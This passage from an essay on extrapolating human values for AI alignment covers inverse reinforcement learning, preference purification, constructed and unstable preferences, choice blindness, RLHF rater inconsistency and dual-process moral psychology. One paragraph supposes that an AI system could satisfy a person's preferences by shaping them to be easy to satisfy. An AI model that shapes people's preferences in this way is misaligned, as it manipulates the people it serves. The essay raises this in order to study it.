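De Font-Reaulx adds that values are evidence for other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that almost everyone values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. Such inferences let the observer predict her attitude to things she has never encountered, including disasters that have never happened.

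This is a good reply to the claim that anything could be true of Fred, and it rightly gives the anti-rational theory a very low probability from the start. But that low probability is an assumption about planners, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as approximately rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone.

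Even if the observer assumes full rationality, some ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists deal with it. If a person's behaviour fits the reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, it fits every reward of the form

$$\tilde{r} = r(s,a) - h(s) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_{\text{next}})\right]$$

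equally well. Here $h$ can be any function that gives a number to each situation, $\mathbb{E}[h(s_{\text{next}})]$ is its average over the situations the action could lead to, weighted by how likely each one is, and $\beta$ is how much the person values the next period compared with this one. The extra terms pay the person in advance for reaching a good situation and take the payment back later.

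One reward function rewards Miriam for a winter without flu. Another gives her the full reward at the moment of vaccination and nothing for the healthy winter. As long as the vaccine works, she behaves the same way under both. But if she learned that a new strain had made the vaccine useless, she would skip it under the first and still get it under the second. Extrapolation involves this sort of change, because telling people things they didn't know alters what they expect their actions to achieve. Two accounts of Miriam's values that both fit everything she does today can therefore predict different choices if she "knew more".

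Economists usually remove the ambiguity by adding a restriction, for example that the reward for one particular action in each situation is already known. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong restriction can fit past behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Experiments can do better, since according to a proof they cite, watching a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments fixes the rewards up to a constant. They also report that some predictions about new situations hold whichever of the equally well-fitting rewards is correct. But watching people in more environments helps only if the observer already knows how they plan. Otherwise the observer can't tell the anti-rational Fred from the rational one, because the two behave the same way in every environment.

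*Human irrationality* (2021) found that an observer with a correct model of someone's biases can learn more about their reward than it could from a perfectly rational person. A rational Fred takes the cake whether he likes it slightly or enormously more than salad, but if he wavers when the difference is small, his choices also reveal how large it is. But in the same experiments, an observer that mistook a systematic bias for random error could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether.

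### Are the assumptions discovered or chosen?

Scientists can test some of these assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes much apparently irrational behaviour to missing or false memories. If Fred buys milk when he already has some, he may have forgotten the first carton rather than wanted two. Psychologists can test his memory without deciding what he ought to want, and Fred would agree that he made a mistake.

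Fred's choices are harder to interpret when the supposed error is part of what he wants. On Monday he orders salad for Tuesday's lunch, but on Tuesday he chooses cake instead. Many people weigh immediate rewards much more heavily than later ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, and an experimenter could measure how strongly Fred does this. The measurement wouldn't show whether he was too strict on Monday or too weak on Tuesday, so someone has to decide which preference an extrapolation should follow.

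*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also found a technical limit for observers who assume hyperbolic discounting, even with unlimited data. In general, the reward remained too ambiguous for them to compute what the person should do under a different form of discounting. An AI would have to make this computation to remove Fred's impatience while keeping his other values. So the observer may know enough to predict Fred as he is, but too little to work out what he would do with more self-control. Prior knowledge about the rewards may not change this much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended its analysis to include such knowledge and found it "largely unchanged".

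Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share some normative assumptions. An AI could discover these assumptions by studying them like any other fact about people, even though they don't follow from the behaviour of the person being judged. But this agreement is limited. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions can change how a person assesses their own values.

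It seems that psychologists can discover what causes Fred's choices, and sometimes that he regards one of those causes as a mistake. If he has no view, or gives a different one each time he is asked, anyone who calls the cause a mistake is making that judgment for him.

### Economists on removing errors

Economists have argued about the same step for other reasons. They traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfied people's preferences, and assumed that these preferences were stable and didn't depend on irrelevant details of the situation. When psychologists found that choices do depend on such details, many economists treated the deviations as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) called this approach "preference purification" and argued against it in *Preference purification and the inner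 rational agent*.

They object that it divides each person into a rational agent with consistent preferences and an outer psychological shell that stops the agent from acting on them. Suppose Fred takes whichever dish is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cake on some days and salad on others. Position seems irrelevant to what he should eat, so a purifier would call at least one of these choices a mistake and look for his true ranking. But if Fred had unlimited intelligence, memory and attention and kept his present feelings, he would notice that cake tempts him more when it is at the front. It does, so he wouldn't be wrong about anything. Perfect reasoning would give him a single ranking only if he already had one or had some further reason to want one.

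This matters for extrapolation because "knew more" and "thought faster" both improve Fred's reasoning. If his feelings about lunch depend on the layout of the counter, they could still depend on it after these improvements, even though he would understand the layout very well.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the economists' programme by distinguishing two meanings of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural reading, purified preferences are Fred's own preferences, corrected to meet a standard of coherence, and economists don't have to suppose that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside him. Similarly, an editor can correct the spelling in a letter without believing that there is a perfect speller inside the writer.

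That answers the psychological charge well. But coherence is a weaker guide to correcting preferences than a dictionary is to correcting a text. It requires Fred to rank cake and salad the same way wherever they stand on the counter, and either ranking would satisfy it. The defence therefore shows that correcting preferences makes sense, but not that each person's preferences can be corrected in only one way.

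Not everyone who wants to correct mistakes accepts the whole programme. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that their critic, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, doesn't fully endorse it. Someone can correct Fred's belief that a cake is free of nuts, to which he is allergic, without believing that Fred has a complete ranking of every lunch. There is a fact about whether the cake contains nuts, and Fred already wants to avoid them. The diamond in Yudkowsky's story works the same way.

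The dispute now extends to AI. Companies train language models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) aims to design training that identifies biases in the ratings and reduces their influence, so that models come closer to deliberate reasoning. This applies the economists' programme to AI training, and it faces the same difficulty. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every such correction relies on judgments from outside the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable. They think these judgments are legitimate but want designers to make them openly, using richer models of what values are.

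### Experiments on constructed preference

So far, the problem has been how to infer people's preferences from their choices, if those preferences exist. Many experiments suggest that people often have no stored preference and instead form one when asked. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

In the best-known demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), students chose between pairs of bets with nearly the same average value and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Someone with a settled ranking should ask a higher price for the bet they prefer. But 127 of the 173 students in the first experiment priced the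 risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The opposite inconsistency was much rarer, so random mistakes can't explain the pattern. The usual explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when setting a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when choosing.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the students had no reason to take imaginary bets seriously, were confused, or distrusted psychologists. They then designed experiments to rule out most of these, including one that compared students who played for real money with students who didn't. When students who weren't playing for money chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the risky one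 about 56% of the time. With real money, the figure was about 70%. Carelessness was therefore not the main cause, and Grether and Plott accepted that the effect was real.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed that an irrelevant number could influence what people say they would pay. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Some students could end up really buying, depending on a random draw. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those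 in the bottom fifth offered $16.

The students' answers were still orderly. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a less useful trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. They seemed to know which of two similar things they liked better, but not how much either was worth to them. An AI that only needs Fred's ranking of similar things might therefore find it easily. But an AI that has to trade one of his values against another needs to know how much of one he would give up for the other, and the arbitrary number changed how much the students would give up.

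Studies of choice blindness suggest that people may not recognise their own choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. When they missed one, they readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

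People may not care much about their taste in faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark on a printed form how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A hidden sticky patch on the form then replaced two statements with their opposites while leaving the person's marks in place. Participants read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53% argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

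This result doesn't show that the participants had no moral views. People could accept an answer because they trust a form in their own handwriting, misremember one item in a long questionnaire, or see merit in both sides. But the result does undermine a method that a value-reading AI might use, which is to ask Fred why he holds a view and treat a fluent explanation as evidence that he held it all along.

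### Preferences that settle with practice, and values that last

Plott later gave a more optimistic account of anomalies like the ones he and Grether had confirmed. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. On this view, inexperienced people respond impulsively, so an experiment that asks an unfamiliar question only once records their impulsive responses. Fred in the cafeteria would learn which lunch he likes after eating everything on the menu many times.

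Some evidence supports this. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people value the two kinds of bet in repeated auctions with real money. The familiar reversals appeared at first, but after five rounds prices and choices were generally consistent. However, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones*, found that experience of auctions could also produce reversals in the opposite direction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Consistent answers after practice could therefore mean that people have discovered what they want or that they have learned what to say from the market. People also can't practise answering many of the questions that matter most in an extrapolation,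 since Fred can't try out several futures for humanity, as he can with lunches, to see which he prefers.

Later studies found that arbitrary anchors affect valuations less than the original experiments reported. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods or accept for gambles. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Anchors do reliably change people's guesses about facts. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) found large effects in dozens of samples on questions such as the height of Mount Everest. But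 a poor guess about Everest only shows ignorance of a definite fact. Anchoring is evidence against settled values only if it also changes valuations, and the size of that effect clearly depends on the setting.

Broad values are fairly stable when researchers measure them again. In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), Graham, Nosek and colleagues gave 123 students a questionnaire about five moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and purity, and repeated it about five weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.82. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed almost 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people who cared more than others about a value such as security or benevolence generally still did at the end. These measures compare people with one another and average over several questions. They show that Fred remains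 more concerned about fairness than his neighbour, but he could still change his answer about what is fair in a particular case.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, past violent crimes and expected years of life after a transplant. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own most common answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly all of the facts favoured one patient.

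For comparison, someone who answered the same question six to ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their own most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time. So the participants were not answering at random, even in the harder cases. But a change in one answer out of five is a lot if the answer decides who gets a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller study of the same kind of decision, cites other researchers' findings that people's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire also vary somewhat when they retake it.

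Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then grouped people by whether their answers and weights were more or less stable than the median. In one group of 55, the answers to repeated cases were relatively unstable but the weights stayed much the same. These people may have had settled priorities and applied them imperfectly. In another group of 153, the answers were also relatively unstable, and the weights shifted considerably between sessions. Changed answers can therefore have different causes. Since the study divided people at the median, the group sizes don't measure what share of people have unsettled values.

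Keswani and colleagues could not tell which changes were genuine changes of mind. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which might mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Choices alone may not distinguish these explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. Given the choice-blindness experiments, we should be careful about how much weight to put on those reasons.

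### What an unstable answer implies for idealised values

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on training data for AI, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from three sources of unstable answers. Someone with a non-attitude has no view and answers to be cooperative. Someone with a constructed preference assembles a view from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact arises from the way an answer is collected, such as through a poorly designed question. A genuine preference tends to last over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. Deciding whose answers express a real view can change what an AI learns. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved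 by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

These categories matter for extrapolation because more thought would affect them differently. Suppose Fred supports government surveillance on Monday, after reading about a bombing, and opposes it on Thursday, after reading about a secret police force. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research suggesting that people hold many considerations about a political topic and sample a few of them when asked. If this fully explains Fred's changes of mind, an idealised Fred who kept every consideration in mind at once would stop changing his answer. His present instability would result from limited attention, and his extrapolated view could still be determinate.

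But Fred would also need to know how much each consideration counts. If his weights are already settled, considering everything together gives him an answer. But he may set them while thinking, as some people in the kidney study may have done, and then more thought gives him more opportunities to set them but doesn't by itself determine how. In that study, people who took longer over the repeated cases were slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how difficult each case was for them. This modest correlation covers seconds of thought rather than years, so it can't show that long reflection makes people less consistent, but it does count against assuming that instability disappears when people think for longer.

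Giving consistent answers doesn't show that a person has a settled value either. Fred might give the same answer for thirty years because his value is settled, or because nobody ever put the question to him differently. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of something as how they would judge it if they encountered it. This works well for a scorpion in the bedroom, which people would dislike however they came across it. For surveillance, the definition may pick out several judgments, one for each way of encountering the question.

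An AI that asks Fred what he wants can also influence his answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system that learns from their responses also helps to produce them. Such a system could satisfy Fred's preferences completely by shaping them to be easy to satisfy. If asking changes what Fred wants, reading $v_0$ is already a step in the extrapolation, and the questions act as the first considerations he meets.

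One way to avoid this problem is to start from all of Fred's dispositions instead of a single list of values. It may be a definite fact that he opposes surveillance after reading about secret police and supports it after reading about a bombing, and the AI could take both facts as input without deciding which shows his real view. It wouldn't have to invent a $v_0$ he doesn't have. But the idealisation procedure would still need a way to choose which of his dispositions to develop and which to correct, and whether the answer is really Fred's depends on whether he has his own way of making that choice.

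## One value-clarifying process or several: evidence from psychology and philosophy

Suppose Fred has stopped eating pork. A bad sausage once made him ill, he worries about how farmers treat pigs, his new friends are vegetarians, and he can't explain why he would eat a pig but not a dog. All of these are reasons to avoid pork. But at Christmas, his mother serves the ham she has cooked every year since he was a child. The smell no longer makes him feel sick, one slice won't affect any pig, and refusing it would hurt her. An AI might be able to predict whether Fred eats the ham, but to extrapolate his values, it also needs to know which of these considerations should prevail by his own standards.

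### What would count as one procedure

To have a single value-clarifying procedure, Fred would need a rule that determines which of his reactions, arguments and meta-preferences prevail when they conflict. The rule has to give the same answer if the same conflict comes up later, unless he has learned something relevant. It also has to cover conflicts he hasn't met yet. Finally, it has to be possible for him to misapply the rule, or else anything he did would count as following it. When Carlsmith doubts that people are already running one definite computation, he is mainly doubting that they meet this last requirement.

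Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a shopkeeper sometimes forgets to carry a digit. She seems to be adding badly, but her answers also fit some strange rule that she follows perfectly. In practice, we call it bad addition because she corrects herself when the slip is pointed out, and reaches the same total whoever points it out. This doesn't fully answer Kripke, since a strange enough rule could fit her corrections too, but it suggests a test for Fred. When he notices that he has treated two similar conflicts differently, he should correct himself in the same direction however he came to notice. If he chooses to eat ham when his mother raises the inconsistency, but chooses to spare pigs when a friend does, nobody can say which choice is the error without deciding for him.

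The rule can have many parts. A court of nine judges who often disagree still has one procedure if it has a voting rule, whereas nine strangers locked in a room have no such rule, even though they will eventually do something. So finding several processes in Fred's head doesn't show that he lacks a procedure. Whether he has one depends on how the results of those processes combine.

### Six ways to change a value

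Psychologists and philosophers have described at least six processes that can change what a person values:

| Process | What it responds to | How it could change Fred's view of pork |
|---|---|---|
| Learned emotional response | Good and bad experiences | The bad sausage makes the smell disgusting |
| Forecasting outcomes | Beliefs about what will happen | He learns how farms work and wants fewer pigs to live that way |
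| Rule-following | Instruction and classification | He was taught not to be cruel, and comes to count pig farming as cruelty |
| Conformity | The approval of a group | His friends find meat distasteful, and so does he |
| Reasoning for consistency | Comparison between cases | He sees no relevant difference between pigs and dogs |
| After-the-fact justification | The need to explain himself | He tells a colleague he did it for the climate, and starts to care about the climate |

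Consistency reasoning looks most like a procedure for clarifying values. In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Campbell and Kumar describe how ordinary people use it. When someone points out that they have judged two similar cases differently, they either find a relevant difference or change one of the judgments. But suppose Fred eats pigs but not dogs, and finds no relevant difference between them. Consistency requires only that he treat them alike, which he could do by eating both or neither. His disgust at eating dogs probably decides which.

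People may not know which of these processes has changed their minds. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked students about welfare policies and told them which party supported each one. Liberal students favoured even a harsh policy if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured even a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups attributed their opinions to the policy's content. Explaining a choice can also affect later choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran the experiments in which people defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), they asked participants to choose again between the same faces. People who had accepted the photograph they originally rejected became more likely to choose it.

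### Trolleys and brain scans

The most famous evidence for separate processes in moral judgment comes from two dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove. Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* that people judge the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch.

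They tested this with 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal" violations like pushing the stranger, some were impersonal ones like keeping the money from a lost wallet, and some were non-moral choices like whether to take a bus or a train. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged whether the proposed actions were appropriate. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that other studies had linked to emotion and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, participants also took longer to approve of a personal violation than to reject one, but showed no such delay on the other dilemmas. Greene and colleagues concluded that people who approved had to overcome an emotional response first.

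McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* and found that the delay depended on only a few dilemmas, in which almost nobody approved of the action. Emotion may not be the whole explanation either. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), Nichols and Mallon replaced the people in the dilemmas with teacups and added a rule against breaking them. Participants still drew a similar distinction between the two kinds of case, although few people feel strongly about teacups. They may therefore have been applying rules in the original dilemmas as well.

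In *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012) included cases where following a moral rule is the counterintuitive choice, such as refusing to tell a harmless white lie. Brain activity depended more on whether a judgment was counterintuitive than on whether it followed a rule or aimed at the best outcome. This makes it hard to attribute rule-based judgments to an emotional part of the brain and outcome-based judgments to a reasoning part.

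Greene and colleagues called their division into personal and impersonal cases a "first cut", and they said they had not shown that any judgment was right or wrong. A follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), found that areas associated with abstract reasoning and control become active when people resolve difficult personal dilemmas. So the brain recruits additional processes when these responses conflict, but activity in those areas doesn't show what rule, if any, determines which response prevails.

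### Learned value and calculated value

Cushman (2013) proposed that one process attaches value to actions and another to their expected outcomes, which corresponds to two kinds of learning algorithm in computer science. He argued against contrasting emotion with reason because each process involves both. Preferring to save five people rather than one requires caring about lives, and reacting against pushing someone requires processing information about the push, including whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect.

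A model-free algorithm learns the value of an action from experience without storing why the action is good. Suppose it expects a value of 1.3 from pressing a lever and receives 2.0. It raises its estimate part of the way, to 1.5 for example. In general,

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, about 0.29 here. The algorithm also treats reaching a valuable action as a reward in itself, so value spreads backwards along a chain of actions that ends in something good. A model-based algorithm stores what leads to what, and values an action $a$ by its possible outcomes $o$:

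$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome and $U(o)$ is its value. This is more flexible but takes much more computation.

Rats seem to choose actions both by predicting their outcomes and by relying on value the actions themselves have acquired. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, lets it eat until it no longer wants food, and returns it to the lever. A rat that only predicted outcomes would not press. Under some conditions rats do stop, but under others they keep pressing, as if pressing had become valuable in itself.

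Cushman describes evidence that people have something similar in moral cases. Participants in one experiment performed pretend acts of violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. They knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they made similar nonviolent movements or watched someone else perform the pretend violence. Other researchers asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a footballer break his leg. Dislike of the harmless stabbing and similar acts strongly predicted whether people would reject sacrificing one person to save others, even when the tests were two years apart. Distress at harmful outcomes predicted it weakly or not at all.

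Perhaps Fred dislikes pushing people because he got into trouble for it as a child. When a push would save five lives, his dislike could be like the full rat's habit, an outdated guide to consequences. Or it could be one of his values, in which case where it came from would matter no more than where his other values came from. The learning theory explains how he acquired the dislike, but not which of these it is.

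The theory may not explain moral judgment as well as it explains rats' behavior. Ayars (2016) objects that people learn to find many actions unpleasant without judging them wrong, and that there is little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments. There is better evidence that people use model-free learning when their choices affect others' welfare. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that participants relied more on model-free learning when learning to avoid painful shocks to a stranger than when learning to avoid shocks to themselves.

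Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which produces reflexive approach and withdrawal. She describes the three as experts who each vote for an action. The model adds up their valuations and converts the total into a probability. If doing nothing scores zero, then

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_{\text{model-based}} + V_{\text{model-free}} + V_{\text{Pavlovian}})}}$$

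where $\beta$ is how closely choices follow the total. To see how this works with invented numbers, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model-based system scores saving the five at +4, whether Fred has to push the stranger or open a trapdoor under him. If the other two systems together score the push at −6 and the trapdoor at −2, Fred has a 12% chance of approving the push and an 88% chance of approving the trapdoor. The outcome is the same in both cases.

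This supports unity in one respect, because three processes combine under a single formula, like the judges and their voting rule. But each system's contribution can vary. Crockett cites evidence that stress shifts control away from the model-based system and makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for five. If stress halved that system's contribution in the trapdoor case, Fred's chance of approving would fall from 88% to 50%. Someone extracting his procedure would have to decide how stressed he should be. Fred might say that stress shouldn't affect his moral judgments, and then an extrapolation could reasonably remove its effect. But he might instead distrust his calm judgment, because he thinks only a calm person could consider dropping a man through a trapdoor.

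Crockett also suggests that people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect because they tend to abandon a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. If the trolley can be diverted onto a side track where a man is standing, his death is separate from the rescue, so someone can stop thinking about it and still count the five people saved. In the trapdoor case, the man's death stops the trolley, so someone who stops thinking there never gets to the rescue. Counting each life saved as +1 and the death as −1, a complete calculation gives 4 in both cases. Someone who ignores the death and everything that follows from it gets 5 for the side track and 0 for the trapdoor.

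If this explanation is right, an extrapolated Fred who could think the cases through without flinching might no longer see a difference between them. However, many philosophers still defend the distinction after years of thought, and not all of them seem to be flinching. An extrapolation that removed the reflex might correct an error in Fred's thinking, or it might remove part of what alerts him to something he cares about.

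These systems also train each other. Cushman reports evidence that imagined outcomes and other people's advice can change the learned value of an action. Model-free learning also appears to help control what enters working memory. His example is someone who keeps the rule "suppress emotions" in mind during a poker game and drops it afterwards, when the players are joking over beers. Fred's reasoning can therefore retrain his feelings, which in turn partly determine what he reasons about. The two will tend to agree on matters he has dealt with many times, and may disagree on others.

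### Do people keep judgments they have no reasons for?

If reasons have little effect on moral judgments, giving Fred better arguments won't reveal much about his values. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy 2000), which told students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of participants said this was OK. An interviewer then argued against participants' reasons for calling it wrong, for example by reminding them that nobody was harmed, but the figure rose only to 32%. Many people said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards.

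In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that participants didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

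In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved, and an interviewer challenged their reasons much as Haidt's interviewer had. None changed their judgment, and 15 agreed with a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, they all accepted that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they had to assume the act was harmless.

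A third study followed 53 students and counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted there was no harm and held no principle that would condemn the act anyway. Only 14 met both conditions. Three of them disapproved of the act, and one stuck to that judgment in the puzzled way Haidt described. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of lecture notes, treats that one person as a reason to be cautious about saying the effect has gone away.

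Researchers still disagree about how common moral dumbfounding is. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues found that 20% and 16% of participants in two later samples admitted to having no reasons. Including people who only declared that the act was wrong raised the figures to 32% and 24%. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, the same team argued that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgment depends on it. They required participants to offer the reason themselves and apply it to other cases, and few applied harm-based reasons consistently. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), they reported that having to remember something else at the same time can make people less likely to give reasons.

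Royzman's findings make the interviews much weaker evidence that people make judgments without reasons. The findings also suggest that most people's judgments respond to what they actually believe about harm.

A student who goes along with an interviewer may still privately hold a reason they have stopped defending aloud. But McHugh's requirement that people apply a reason consistently is close to the test for having a procedure, and most people seem to fail it for at least this kind of reason. Fred may expect harm from what Julie and Mark did, and care about harm, without having a settled rule for when possible harm makes an act wrong.

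### A common scale and an arbiter

The best evidence for a single process comes from studies of how the brain compares very different things. People can easily choose between a meal and a sum of money, so economists have long treated people as if they put every option on one scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined data from 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked how much people valued several kinds of reward. They concluded that this area represents value on a common scale. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a related view, on which all intuitive decisions compare options by how pleasant or unpleasant they feel.

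Hayden and Niv disagree, arguing in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021) that people can choose consistently without calculating a value for each option. A person could learn directly which action to take in which situation, or use a simple rule of thumb, and an economist could still describe the choices with a scale of values. Brain activity that rises and falls with value might reflect something else that changes with value. Their argument means that the imaging results alone can't establish a common scale, though it doesn't rule one out.

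Even if such a scale exists, it would show what Fred values most when he chooses. A smoker who desperately wants to quit may put a cigarette at the top of the scale every time he lights one. And if a person constructs a preference when someone asks him a question, the scale will contain that constructed value too. So a common scale could explain how people manage to act, but it wouldn't show that they have a stable way of deciding what is worth wanting.

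*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes a rule that goes further. In this model, the brain tracks how uncertain the model-based and model-free estimates are and acts on the more certain one. A rat that has pressed a lever only a few times hasn't learned a reliable value for pressing, so it does better to plan by thinking about the food, and it stops pressing when it is full. After long training, the learned value is reliable but planning still introduces errors, so habit takes over. The model explains why rats show both patterns, and its rule for choosing between processes is the kind the test requires.

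Still, the rule works because both systems estimate the same quantity, future reward. If Fred applied it to the footbridge, he would have to treat his horror of pushing as a forecast that a better one could replace. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to push a stranger to his death doesn't regard that judgment as a forecast. Using the rule to clarify Fred's values would therefore favor one side of a moral disagreement before he had considered it.

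Extrapolation would also disturb the balance between the systems. Kool and colleagues (2018) review work that explains the competition between habit and planning as a trade-off between effort and accuracy, with planning being more accurate but taking more effort. An idealised Fred who "thought faster" could plan with almost no effort, so on this account his habits would lose most of their influence. He might see this as an improvement, since many habits are only shortcuts. But a planner also needs goals, and Cushman points out that its rewards could in principle attach to actions as well as to outcomes. Making planning easier doesn't settle whether not pushing people is one of Fred's goals or only a shortcut, and he would keep refusing to push only if it is a goal.

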